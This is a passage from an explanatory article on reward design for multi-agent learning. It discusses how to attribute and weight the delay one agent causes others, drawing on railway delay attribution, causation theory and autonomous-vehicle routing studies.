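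This rule determines how most delay minutes are assigned. According to the Rail Delivery Group's *Delay Attribution Review* (2020), an industry report to the regulator, reactionary delay made up about 70% of all delay minutes, up from about 60% ten years earlier. Around 400 people worked directly on attribution. Companies disputed about 40% of incidents, and roughly a quarter of those disputes changed the result, so about nine in ten of the original decisions stood. Attribution mostly left out delays of less than 3 minutes, although they came to about 35% of the total. PRIMAL's 10-step threshold also leaves out short delays.

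It isn't always clear where a chain of causes begins. In a case in the Access Disputes Committee's *ADA35 Determination*, a cable fire led to overcrowding, which delayed Chiltern's trains at stations. Network Rail moved these delays from the fire to Chiltern, under a code for passengers getting on and off. Chiltern argued that the delays should stay with Network Rail, because the fire had caused the crowding.

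Attributing the whole chain of delay to its first cause also gives everyone further along less reason to contain it. The Rail Delivery Group gives the example of a train company whose crew shortage worsens the knock-on delay from a track fault. ORR reported the opposite complaint from train companies, that the extra delay was not reliably attributed to Network Rail when it handled a company's breakdown badly. The robots have the same problem. If B could let C cross first and lose only 2 steps, it should, but under the railway's rule B is charged nothing for C's 5 steps and so has no reason to. B's removal charge of 5 would give it a reason to let C cross first.

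The rules allow joint responsibility in only a few cases. ORR's *Approval of proposals for amendment to the April 2023 Delay Attribution Principles* (2023) describes one, involving a passenger who falls ill. The train company is responsible for the delay if nothing stops the train from passing. Network Rail is responsible if passengers can reach the train but the ill person has fallen, or might fall, over the platform edge. The two share responsibility if the incident on the platform blocks both the passengers and the train. In joint cases, a contract clause in Law Insider's *Network Rail performance Clause Samples* assigns Network Rail 50% of the minutes, which is also the Shapley value for two equal causes.

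Members of the 2020 review group disagreed about extending the use of shared codes. Supporters thought that shared codes would describe many incidents better and weaken a culture of blame. Opponents feared that nobody would bother to find the underlying cause if the cost would be split anyway. That objection is serious on a railway, where it can be hard to tell whether a train brought down the overhead wires or faulty wires damaged the train. It matters less in a simulator, where the incident can be rerun with either possible cause removed.

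Some minutes of delay have no culprit, but the system still has to assign them to someone. It assigns unexplained delays to Network Rail by default. It also assigns Network Rail the delays from weather, trespass and vandalism "for regulatory reasons", according to Network Rail's *Public performance measure and delay responsibility*, although a test of causation would not make Network Rail responsible for the weather.

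The compensation scheme charged each train company for the delay it imposed on others, using the delay it caused to its own trains as a proxy. ORR proposed to replace the proxy with the actual delay to other companies, but dropped the plan for the five years from 2019 after companies objected that it would make attribution more costly and complex, and hinder cooperation. A designer with a simulator can measure the actual delay to other agents with much less effort.

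### Causes and blame

Lawyers and philosophers often start from the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Removing one robot applies this test to delay, so it has the same known flaw. In the one-lane corridor, C would still have been delayed if only A or only B had been removed, so neither counts as a cause even though somebody held C up.

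Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of actual causation (the causation of a particular event) that handle such cases. In one version, A's staying is a cause of C's delay if other facts could be changed, such as by moving B, so that A's choice would decide whether C gets through. Further conditions rule out changes that would create causes where there were none.

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) used this version in a reward. An agent can camp safely for 10 points or, with less effort, unsafely for 20. Unsafe camping burns down the forest, which takes away 100 points, but a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway. An ordinary learner loses the 100 points either way, so it camps unsafely and ends with −80 instead of −90. Herlau's agent loses them only to the extent that it is to blame for a cause of the fire. With full blame for unsafe camping,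 it gets 10 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, and it learned to camp safely.

Many people would agree with that verdict on the camper. As a delay charge, though, the method has the same problem that the Shapley value has with the broken-down robot. A camper who camped safely lost 10 points and saved no trees, and A would similarly move aside without helping C.

Hana Chockler and Halpern defined an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's action makes a difference. In the one-lane corridor, B has to move before A's action makes a difference, so k is 1 and A is half responsible. When the robots are side by side, k is 0 and each is fully responsible. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are no better than removal for dividing compensation.

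Agents also react to each other, which can change who counts as a cause. Suppose B parked behind A only because A had already blocked the corridor. If A had been elsewhere, B would have parked elsewhere too, and C would have gone straight through. If A is removed while B stays fixed, the delay attributed to A is 0. If the full simulation is rerun without A, so that B can react, the delay attributed to A is 12.

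*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that the usual definitions of causation neglect how agents react to one another. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Halpern and Pearl's definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. The paper's definition takes account of the information on which each agent acted. In tests on the card game Goofspiel, correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% under one method and up to 112% under another.

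### Who is in whose way?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to asking who causes a harm. He argued that such harm is reciprocal and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, and there had been no conflict until the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen.

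When two robots arrive at a doorway together, each is in the other's way. Suppose robot A needs 2 steps to get through and robot B, which is carrying a long load, needs 6. If A goes first, B waits 2 steps, and if B goes first, A waits 6. Calling one of them the cause of the delay therefore amounts to giving the other the right of way.

A full charge with absence as the baseline handles this well because it falls on whichever robot goes first. A would be charged 2 for going first and would lose 6 steps by waiting, so it goes. B would be charged 6 for going first and would lose 2 steps by waiting, so it waits. They lose 2 steps in total, the lowest possible, and the designer doesn't have to decide who is to blame. If the designer instead gives B the right of way and charges only A, B goes first without being charged and A waits 6 steps.

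Coase's objection matters more when the two robots are equally fast. If each needs 3 steps, a robot loses 3 steps by waiting and is charged 3 for going first, so the charge gives neither robot a reason to prefer one over the other. They need a convention for who goes first, and training can produce one.

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), Pal, Philion and colleagues trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. The reward had no term for right of way, and after a crash both cars paid the same penalty, whoever was responsible. At a junction copied from a real one, cars that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time.

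That figure covers all pairs of cars, including those in the same lane, which could hardly overtake each other on their fixed tracks. The junction also had traffic signals. The cars were trained to maximize their total reward, so each car's delay already counted in the objective. The experiment shows that a designer may not need to write priority rules by hand, but it doesn't show that cars trained only for their own reward would learn courteous ones.

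The convention also need not favour whoever arrives first. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, simulated a junction with equal traffic in both directions. North–south cars learned to go and east–west cars to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the opposite happened in the other 492. A designer who had decided in advance that east–west cars caused the delay would have contradicted the convention in about half the runs. It is safer to charge whichever car goes first, or to see which convention emerges before setting a baseline that depends on it.

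A charge can also leave the convention in place and correct only its worst results. Mashayekhi and colleagues added a penalty, which they call guilt, for a car that uses its right of way when the other car has already lost much more by waiting. Cars with priority learned to give way in those cases, and the number of cars with the longest delay, 6 time steps, fell from 650 to 425.

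## Choosing how heavily others' delay should count

After measuring a delay and dividing it among its causes, the designer still has to choose how much weight to give it. In the corridor, robot A loses 4 steps by moving aside and delays robot B by 12 steps if it doesn't. Any weight above 1/3, whether 0.4, 1 or 2, therefore makes A give way, because the charge for B's delay is then more than 4 steps.

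The weights stop being equivalent when detours vary in length. If B's detour is only 3 steps, a weight of 2 makes the charge 6, so A moves aside and the two robots lose 4 steps instead of 3. With a weight of 1/2, A stays unless the detour is longer than 8 steps, so B takes a 7-step detour that A could have prevented by losing 4 steps. In general, A gives way when the detour is longer than 4/w steps, and the group gains when it is longer than 4, so only a weight of 1 leads A to the right choice for every length.

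Whether it is worse to set the weight too high or too low depends on whether A's loss or B's detour varies. If moving aside always delays A by 4 steps, too high a weight wastes at most 4 steps per blockage, while a weight of 0.1 lets A force B into detours of up to 40 steps. If B's detour is always 12 steps and A's loss varies, a weight of 2 can make A give up nearly 24 steps to spare B 12.

A higher weight can make up for delay that the designer fails to measure. In the charging queue, a robot that joined when an hour of work was waiting imposed 4.2 hours of delay, of which only 0.8 fell on robots arriving in the first hour. A designer who measures only that hour could use a weight of about 5. But that weight would set too high a penalty for a robot that finds the charger free, because most of the delay it causes comes within the hour.

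Poor observation is harder to fix this way. Suppose again that A cannot see B coming and that B turns up on one visit in five, so staying delays B by an average of 2.4 steps per visit. Any weight above 5/3 makes A move aside on every visit, giving up 4 steps to save B an average of 2.4.

### Two roads and a hundred cars

In the corridor, changing the weight either reverses A's choice or has no effect. When many agents share a road, their behaviour changes more gradually with the weight. Suppose 100 cars drive between two towns every morning. One road always takes 1 hour, and the other takes x/100 hours when x cars use it. Selfish drivers choose the second road as long as it takes less than an hour, so all 100 end up there and the trip takes an hour, just as it would if the second road didn't exist.

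Each car on the second road adds 1/100 of an hour to the time of every other car there, so it imposes a delay of about x/100 hours, the same as its own travel time. With a charge at weight w, using the road therefore costs a car (1 + w)x/100. Cars move to the first road until this equals 1 hour:

cars on the second road = 100/(1 + w)

| Weight | Cars on the second road | Hours on the second road | Mean hours, all cars |
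|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

A weight of 1 is best, but a weight of 1/2 or 2 still achieves eight ninths of the possible saving. A weight of 0.1 achieves only a third of it, as does a weight of 10, which leaves the fast road almost empty.

Errors in the weight can matter more in real traffic. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) cites research on tolls by Sharon and others, who found that underestimating the delay a car imposes can leave traffic about as slow as it would be with no toll. The corridor shows one way this can happen, since a weight of 0.3 there works no better than a weight of 0.

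### The same choice on other scales

Researchers often express the weight differently. In a reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

reward after the exchange = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

An agent's choices depend only on the ratio of the two multipliers, so the exchange is equivalent to weighting others' delay by (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). When s is 1/n, the weight is 1 and every agent receives the team average.

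Social value orientation is a measure from social psychology of how much a person values other people's welfare relative to their own. It takes the form of an angle φ:

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

The equivalent weight is tan φ. At 90°, only the other's reward counts.

| | Weight | Fraction kept, 2 agents | Fraction kept, 100 agents | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
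| Threshold in the corridor | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 18° |
| Team reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 45° |

A reward exchange covers more than delay. If B earns a large reward for a delivery, A gets part of it, whether or not A affected the delivery. The exchange also leaves the group's total reward unchanged, whereas a delay charge lowers the total because no agent receives it.

### How much of its reward can an agent keep?

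The self-interest level is the largest fraction of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation still pays for all. Suppose A and B are equally often the one in the way. With a reward exchange, A loses 4s by moving aside and 12(1 − s) by staying, so it moves if

4s < 12(1 − s), or s < 0.75

The corridor's self-interest level is therefore 0.75. If both robots keep slightly less than three quarters of their reward, giving way pays.

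Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) find the same level for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gains 1 by betraying the other and gives the other 3 by cooperating, the same ratio as 4 steps to 12. They take a high level to mean that agents need to care only a little about each other to cooperate.

The share of its own reward that each agent can keep falls as the group grows. When Willis and colleagues added a third player and held the total benefit of cooperating at 3, the share dropped to 0.6. In a warehouse of a hundred robots where robot A delays only robot B, A receives 1/99 of what B gives away, so each robot could keep only about 3% of its reward.

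Targeted payments avoid this. In another three-player game, each player can help only the next one in a circle. If players give a share only to the player who can help them, they can keep 0.75, as in the two-player game. A delay charge is already targeted, because it depends on the delay A causes and not on the number of robots in the building.

For a simple game, the level follows from the payoffs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training for three games from Melting Pot, a suite of test environments for multi-agent learning:

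- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more are left in the patch. A patch with no apples left never recovers.
- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while the river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing directly.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the whole group or everyone except the eater.

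The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding more. This made the later stages harder, since the agents might already have settled into selfish habits. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four left enough apples to grow back, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. The researchers then lowered the fraction of reward each agent kept, one step at a time, and trained for 9,000 episodes at each step, with five separate runs per game. They chose the largest fraction whose total reward was not statistically worse than the best.

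| Game | Self-interest level | Equivalent weight | Total reward one step above the level | Total reward at the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 | 295 | 540 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 4,173 | 4,613 |

In Commons Harvest, an agent had to count every other agent's reward at up to 0.4 times its own, and in Clean Up at up to 0.5 times. In one recording of Clean Up, an agent became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the other agents' rewards.

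The Commons Harvest estimate looks fairly solid because the total nearly doubles in a single step. The Clean Up estimate depends on the statistical cutoff. The researchers counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the step above the level qualified with a p-value of 0.06. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, as in Commons Harvest.

Reward exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats the shared kind gains later, when others eat the new ones. Cooperating was generally in even a selfish agent's interest, and the group did best when one agent acted selfishly. Willis and colleagues conclude that the game is not a social dilemma, although its design suggests one. A designer can similarly waste effort choosing a weight for others' delay when agents only need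 more training to learn what is good for them.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from agents that had only played alone. Groups trained at the self-interest level did better than those trained on a team reward. The researchers suggest that a larger personal stake makes it easier to learn which actions earned the reward, and may discourage lazy agents. Groups that kept slightly more than the level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The level is thus a cautious estimate, suited to agents that are already selfish.

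### Letting the agent choose the weight

The weight can vary between agents and over time. In SYLPH, the path-finding system from *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, each robot chooses its own social value orientation as it goes, from five settings between 0° and 45°, which correspond to weights from 0 to 1.

The angle applies to one other robot, the partner. To choose the partner, the system computes every robot's shortest path and looks for cells that two paths cross in different directions. Nearby cells count more than distant ones. The robot with the most overlap becomes the partner and remains so until the two paths no longer conflict. The paper argues against using the average reward of all nearby robots, because that would include robots uninvolved in the conflict.

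Two policies learn together. One picks the angle, and its reward is based on the sum of both robots' rewards. The other picks the moves, and its reward is the cosine and sine mixture at the chosen angle. A robot has little reason to choose an unselfish angle when no other robot is in its way. In a conflict, a higher angle can raise the pair's total reward.

Different angles also determine which of two equally fast robots goes first when they meet, whereas a charge with a weight of 1 does not. In SYLPH, the robot with the higher angle yields, and only that robot receives the penalty if their moves would collide.

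The paper tests this with two robots that start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and have to swap places. SYLPH got both robots to their goals, while a modified version of the older PRIMAL system averaged about 1.7 goals out of 2. In mazes with eight robots, adding the social components cut the number of blockages per episode from 14.5 to 1.7. Those components include choosing a partner and exchanging messages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weight alone.

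A comparison with random angles better isolates the effect of choosing the angle. When each robot drew a new random angle at every step, training never settled. Random angles that stayed the same for a whole episode, or until the robot's partner changed, let robots finish some tasks but performed significantly worse than learned angles on all three kinds of map. The angle evidently has to suit the situation rather than just vary.

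A high angle doesn't guarantee considerate behaviour either. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to drive past a pedestrian who wanted to cross, at angles of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. At first, the car learned to drive aggressively even at angles near 90°. The simulated pedestrian was so cautious that it rarely stepped out, so the car never learned that braking would earn the reward for letting someone cross. Crosato and colleagues fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training. With this change, cars with higher angles kept a greater distance and stopped to let the pedestrian go first.

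Their reward also shows that a weight means little unless the parts it weighs share a unit. The car gained 40 points for reaching the end of the road and lost 100 for a collision, while the pedestrian's part of the reward was proportional to walking speed. An angle of 45° multiplies both parts by the same number, but that doesn't make a second of the pedestrian's time count as much as a second of the car's. A delay charge is easier to interpret because both parts are times.

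### Rewards that use a group result or an average

Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020), in *Flatland-RL*, describe a simplified railway simulation that Swiss Federal Railways helped develop for research on rescheduling trains. Each train's reward combines a local and a global part:

reward = α × local reward + β × global reward + penalty for an illegal move

The local reward is −1 for every step until the train reaches its destination. The global reward is 1 for every train once all of them have arrived, and 0 until then. Mohanty and colleagues describe α and β as parameters for tuning collaboration.

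β multiplies the global reward rather than the delay a train causes. A train that delays another by 12 steps still gets this reward in full if every train arrives before the time limit, apart from any discount for getting it later. Raising β therefore mainly discourages blockages that stop a train from arriving at all.

Averages can be just as misleading. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and replaced 377 of them with autonomous cars that learned which route to take. The cars' reward combined four travel times with separate weights: the car's own, the average for autonomous cars, the average for human drivers and the average for everyone. The researchers compared six settings, with three runs each. Four of them were:

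| Setting | What the car minimises | Autonomous cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | 4.6% faster | 0.7% slower | 1.0% faster |
| Social | Half its own time, half everyone's average | 4.2% faster | 0.7% slower | 0.9% faster |
| Altruistic | Everyone's average | 23.1% slower | 0.3% faster | 7.1% slower |
| Malicious | Minus the human drivers' average | 36.3% slower | 5.4% slower | 15.1% slower |

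The other two settings, in which cars acted to benefit their own group or competed with human drivers, gave almost the same results as the selfish setting.

The social setting is nearly selfish, even though it gives equal weight to the car's own time and the group's average time. The average covers cars that set off within 5 minutes of the car in question. If there are 300 of them, including the car itself, each other driver's time has a weight of 0.5/300 and the car's own time has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5/300. Another driver's time therefore counts about 0.003 times as much as the car's own. As this weighting would suggest, the social and selfish cars behaved alike.

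In the altruistic setting, a car's own time counts exactly as much as anyone else's, so the weight is 1. In principle this should have produced the best traffic, but traffic became 7% slower. The reward was probably hard to learn from, as team rewards are, because a car that saves itself a minute lowers an average over 300 cars by only 0.2 seconds, while hundreds of other cars are changing their routes too. Akman and colleagues likewise take the unsteady improvement in these cars' reward as a sign that the behaviour was difficult to learn in their setup.

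The malicious cars show that the training could greatly affect other drivers. They took a long route that had priority at a junction, which may have left human drivers queuing on the side roads.

### The Ingolstadt and Provins experiments

A charge for the delay that each car causes should be easier to learn from than an average. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested one on the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. The reward was:

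reward = −own travel time − weight × imposed delay

The researchers measured imposed delay by rerunning each day's traffic without the car.

The simulation began with only human drivers, who spent 300 simulated days learning which of four routes suited them best. The researchers then replaced some of them with autonomous cars, each of which learned separately for 10,000 days. The remaining human drivers stopped learning and chose routes at random, with the probabilities they had settled on. Nobody learned during the 100-day test that followed. The researchers ran each setup three times.

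In Ingolstadt, with autonomous cars making up 40% of traffic, travel times changed as follows compared with the days before their arrival:

| Weight | Human drivers | Autonomous cars | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 0.1 | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% slower | about 2.5% faster | about 0.4% faster |

At a weight of 0.5, human drivers did better still, but the autonomous cars and traffic as a whole got slower. In Provins, similarly, a weight of 0.1 improved on selfish routing for both groups, while weights of 0.5 and 1 helped human drivers but slowed the autonomous cars. A weight of 1 also made overall travel times worse.

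The best-supported result is the benefit to human drivers of 0.6 percentage points, about three times the standard deviation between runs. That would save about 7 seconds on a 20-minute trip. The improvement for all traffic, 0.4 points, is about as large as the standard deviation. The autonomous cars' own gain of 0.05 points is far too small to show that they benefit from counting others' delay, although Psarou and colleagues report that it appeared consistently across cities, runs and shares of autonomous cars. It is safer to conclude that a weight of 0.1 did not noticeably lengthen their trips.

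With 414 autonomous cars and 10,000 days of training, the reruns added 4.14 million simulations. To reduce that number, Psarou and colleagues tried charging only the most influential cars. They sampled 800,000 combinations of routes and calculated the average total travel time for each route a car might take. The more this average varied between a car's four routes, the more influential they considered the car.

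| Cars charged | Extra simulations, including the ranking | Human drivers | Share of the full benefit to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.14 million | 1.06% slower | 100% |
| Most influential 50% | 2.87 million | 1.17% slower | 82% |
| Most influential 40% | 2.46 million | 1.25% slower | 68% |
| Most influential 10% | 1.22 million | 1.50% slower | 27% |
| Random 10% | 0.42 million | 1.60% slower | 10% |

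Charging the most influential 40% of cars cut the number of simulations by about 40% and kept about two thirds of the benefit, but the charged cars bore more of the burden than the rest.

Ranking the cars may not be worth the extra simulations, though. Charging a random tenth of cars produced a tenth of the benefit. If the benefit keeps growing in proportion, charging a random 59% would produce about 59% of it with 2.46 million simulations. Charging the most influential 40% took the same number of simulations, including those for the ranking, and produced 68%, which is only a little better. If only 10% of cars are charged, the ranking isn't worthwhile, because its 800,000 simulations could instead cover another 19% of the cars. The ranking makes more sense if the designer can reuse it, for example to compare several weights on the same network.

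### Why was the best weight so far below 1?

Psarou and colleagues show that a weight of 0.1 worked better than the higher weights they tried, and that cars changed their routes as the weight rose. They report no experiment that isolates the reason. The result is puzzling because at a weight of 1, if the other cars keep to their routes, a car's own time plus its charge rises and falls with the total time of all cars, as it does with the removal charge in the corridor. No single car then has a reason to leave the combination of routes with the lowest total time.

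Later cars could react to an earlier car's choice, because each car sees estimates based on earlier cars with the same start and destination. But in Provins, 523 vehicles had 517 different pairs of start and destination, so hardly any car had another to react to. A charge at weight 1 should therefore have steered cars almost exactly towards the lowest total time there, but traffic did worse than at lower weights. This suggests that the problem was in the training and that 1 was still the right weight. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

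Noise is one possible explanation. Suppose that removing a car also shifts every other car's travel time randomly by about 2 seconds, because cars catch different gaps at junctions. Across the 1,034 other vehicles in Ingolstadt, these shifts partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 64 seconds in the total. If a better route saves the car itself 20 seconds, the error in its reward is about 6 seconds at a weight of 0.1 and 64 seconds at a weight of 1. The real effect on others also grows with the weight, but at a weight of 1 the noise could obscure even the car's effect on its own travel time. The training method, REINFORCE, is sensitive to chance variation in the reward because it makes a policy more likely to repeat what it did on high-reward days.

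The 2025 study by Psarou and colleagues offers some support for the idea that a charge affects learning separately from incentives. They built a small two-route network in which selfish choices, once settled, already give the lowest total time, so a charge has nothing to correct. Even so, with three different learning methods, the charge cut the autonomous cars' average time from 62–66 seconds to 58–59, and the human drivers' from 64–70 to 51–52. It evidently helped the cars find routes that would have suited selfish cars too.

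In that network, however, a larger weight made learning faster, which seems to contradict the noise explanation. This may be because the network was tiny, so there was less noise to add up, and because the 2025 charge limited how much the effect on any one driver could count. It passed each effect through the hyperbolic tangent, which stays between −1 and 1, so a change of 1 unit in a driver's time counted as 0.76 and a change of 10 units as almost exactly 1. The 2026 charge has no such limit, so a few large random changes can dominate it. Weights in the two studies are therefore not comparable.

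Another possible cause is that all the cars learn at the same time. In the two-road example, each extra car on the second road adds 0.01 hours to the time counted against each car using it at a weight of 0, and 0.02 hours at a weight of 1. If many cars respond to the same crowded road at once, the higher weight makes them more likely to leave it too empty. Cars could also get stuck on a poor combination of routes that would improve only if several cars switched together, like the two robots that both have to move before a third can pass.

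The best weight need not be low when human drivers pay no charge. In the two-road example, suppose 60 of the 100 drivers are human and always take the second road while it is faster. As the weight rises, the 40 autonomous cars move to the first road, and all of them are there at a weight of 2/3. The mean time is then 0.76 hours, and raising the weight to 1 does not increase it.

Human drivers could still undo the benefit in a busier town. With 120 human drivers and 80 autonomous cars, a human driver would replace every autonomous car that left the second road, so that road would still take an hour at any weight. This cannot explain the results in Ingolstadt and Provins, because the human drivers there had stopped learning. For the same reason, the gains there may be larger than they would be in a real city.

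A fairly simple experiment could narrow down the causes by taking the policies trained at a weight of 0.1 and continuing to train them at 1. If total travel time rose, noise or overshooting would be the likely cause, because the cars would be leaving a better combination of routes for a worse one. If it fell, the original runs at high weights had probably become stuck early or needed more than 10,000 days.

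For now, a designer can treat 1 as the correct weight for others' delay and anything lower as a compromise to make training easier. It makes sense to try several weights and compare them by total travel time, since the rewards themselves change with the weight. Psarou and colleagues tried no weights between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.2 in Ingolstadt, so the best weight there could easily be 0.05 or 0.15. If noise is the reason a lower weight is needed, averaging each car's charge over several reruns should allow a higher one, but would take millions more simulations.

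## Turning delay into a frustration cost

A fixed weight counts every minute of delay equally, so the tenth minute of someone's wait adds as much to the blocking agent's penalty as the first. The frustration cost for being held up, introduced at the start, lets minutes count differently. It usually rises faster than the delay, so later minutes add more.

Few papers that use such a cost call it frustration. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto trained lift controllers on squared waiting times and gave fair service as the reason. In *Analytical Delay Models for Signalized Intersections*, Akgungor and Bullen mention frustration, but only as one reason to measure ordinary delay.

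Economists define frustration more strictly. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) develops a formal theory of frustration and anger. *Threats and Anger* (Battigalli, 2025) summarises frustration in that theory as the unavoidable shortfall in the payoff a person expected, so it depends on beliefs. Suppose robot B expects to reach its goal in 20 steps but finds robot A in the corridor, so it now needs at least 32. The shortfall is 12 steps. If B had expected the detour, the shortfall would be zero, although A would still delay it by 12 steps.

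### Ten short delays or one long one

Suppose an agent can either delay ten others by 1 minute each or delay one other by 10 minutes.

| Cost of a delay | Ten agents, 1 minute each | One agent, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 10 |
| Squared | 10 | 100 |
| Each minute beyond the fifth | 0 | 5 |
| Flat charge of 1 for passing 5 minutes | 0 | 1 |

With a linear cost, the agent has no preference between delaying 10 agents by a minute each and delaying one agent by 10 minutes. With a squared cost, it would rather delay 99 agents by a minute each than one agent by 10 minutes, so the group could lose 99 minutes to save 10. With a threshold, like PRIMAL's 10 steps, short delays add no cost, however many agents they affect. Because the charge above the threshold is flat, it also gives the agent no reason to let another through after 5 minutes rather than after an hour.

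A squared cost also depends on the unit of time. One minute squared is 1, but 60 seconds squared is 3,600. If the agent's own time stays linear, switching from minutes to seconds makes another agent's one-minute delay count 60 times as much relative to the agent's own time. Dividing the square by a reference length fixes this. With a reference of 12 steps, a 12-step detour in the corridor counts as 12 and a 3-step detour counts as 0.75. A loses 4 steps by moving aside, so it moves only if B's detour would be 7 steps or more. It lets B take a 6-step detour even though moving aside would waste fewer steps in total, which is right only if short delays matter less.

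The total cost of a delay can grow faster than its length even if the designer doesn't square the wait. If the designer charges one point per step of delay, a 12-step delay costs 12 points. If the designer instead charges the whole wait so far at every step, the same delay costs 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 points, and a delay twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Crites and Barto charged the square of the wait so far at every moment, so each passenger's total cost, ignoring discounting, grew with the cube of the wait.

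Delays from different agents also interact. Suppose one agent has delayed B by 10 minutes and A adds another minute. The squared cost rises from 100 to 121, so A's removal charge is 21. The first agent's removal charge is 120, because without it B would have lost only 1 minute. The two charges total 141, which is more than the whole cost. Shapley values divide the cost correctly, into 110 and 11, but A is still charged 11 for a minute when the charge would have been 1 if B had been on time. A can respond sensibly only if it can observe how late B already is.

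### How people experience waiting

The most direct argument for a rising cost is that people's dislike of waiting does not grow in proportion to time. *Perception of Waiting Time at Signalized Intersections* (Wu, Levinson and Liu, 2009) surveyed people online about a main road with three sets of traffic lights. A quadratic curve described the relationship between actual and perceived waiting better than the alternative. Perceived waiting also explained people's ratings of the signals better than actual waiting did. Drivers preferred to split their wait between junctions, even if this made the total up to 30 seconds longer.

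A squared cost has a similar implication, since two waits of 42 seconds add up to slightly less than one of 60. But a quadratic curve need not be a plain square. Van der Bijl (2010), in *Individual users’ perception of signalised intersections*, also fitted a quadratic model, in which drivers overestimate short and long waits and perceive average ones accurately. As an invented example, suppose a wait of t seconds feels like 10 + 0.5t + 0.005t² seconds. Then 5 seconds feels like 13, 50 like 48, and 120 like 142. Splitting the 120 seconds into two equal waits lowers the total to 116, but splitting it into 24 waits of 5 seconds raises it to 303, because every stop adds a fixed 10 seconds. With a plain square, those 24 stops would total only about 4% as much as the single two-minute wait.

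A designer can sometimes reduce frustration without reducing delay, because perceived waiting depends on more than the length of the wait. *Car drivers' perception and acceptance of waiting time at signalized intersections*, which used a video survey, found that it also depends on the number of stops in the queue and on whether drivers meet one red light after another. Fan, Guthrie and Levinson (2016), in *Perception of Waiting Time at Transit Stops and Stations*, cite evidence that real-time arrival information makes waits at stops seem shorter.

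This evidence supports charging more for long waits when the people waiting are drivers or passengers. It doesn't support squaring the delay of a warehouse robot, because a robot doesn't get frustrated. If one long delay to a robot is worse than several short ones, the reason is something else, such as a missed deadline, and the designer can charge for that instead.

### Impatience and risk

Frustration may also create costs beyond the waiting itself. *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections* (2018) cites evidence that drivers waiting to join a main road grow more impatient with every gap they reject, and may then accept smaller ones. A second paper with the same main title, also from 2018, models this with a formula for the shortest gap a driver will accept:

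next gap = 4 + 0.9 × (current gap − 4), in seconds

In the model, a driver who at first insists on a 7-second gap will accept 6.7 seconds at the next attempt and about 5 after rejecting ten gaps. These figures are assumptions, not measurements.

In this model, heavier traffic on the main road leaves smaller gaps, but impatient drivers on the side road can become so willing to accept small gaps that more of them get through. This looks like an improvement if you measure only delay, because the model doesn't account for the lost safety margin.

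Evidence on what frustrated people do comes mostly from laboratory games about money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Battigalli cites experiments in which self-reported anger predicted rejections better than perceived unfairness did, and others in which rejections depended on the offers players had been led to expect. Angry people will evidently pay to hurt someone who disappointed them. These experiments don't show whether angry people drive worse, and van der Bijl writes only that drivers who find signals unacceptable might run red lights or speed.

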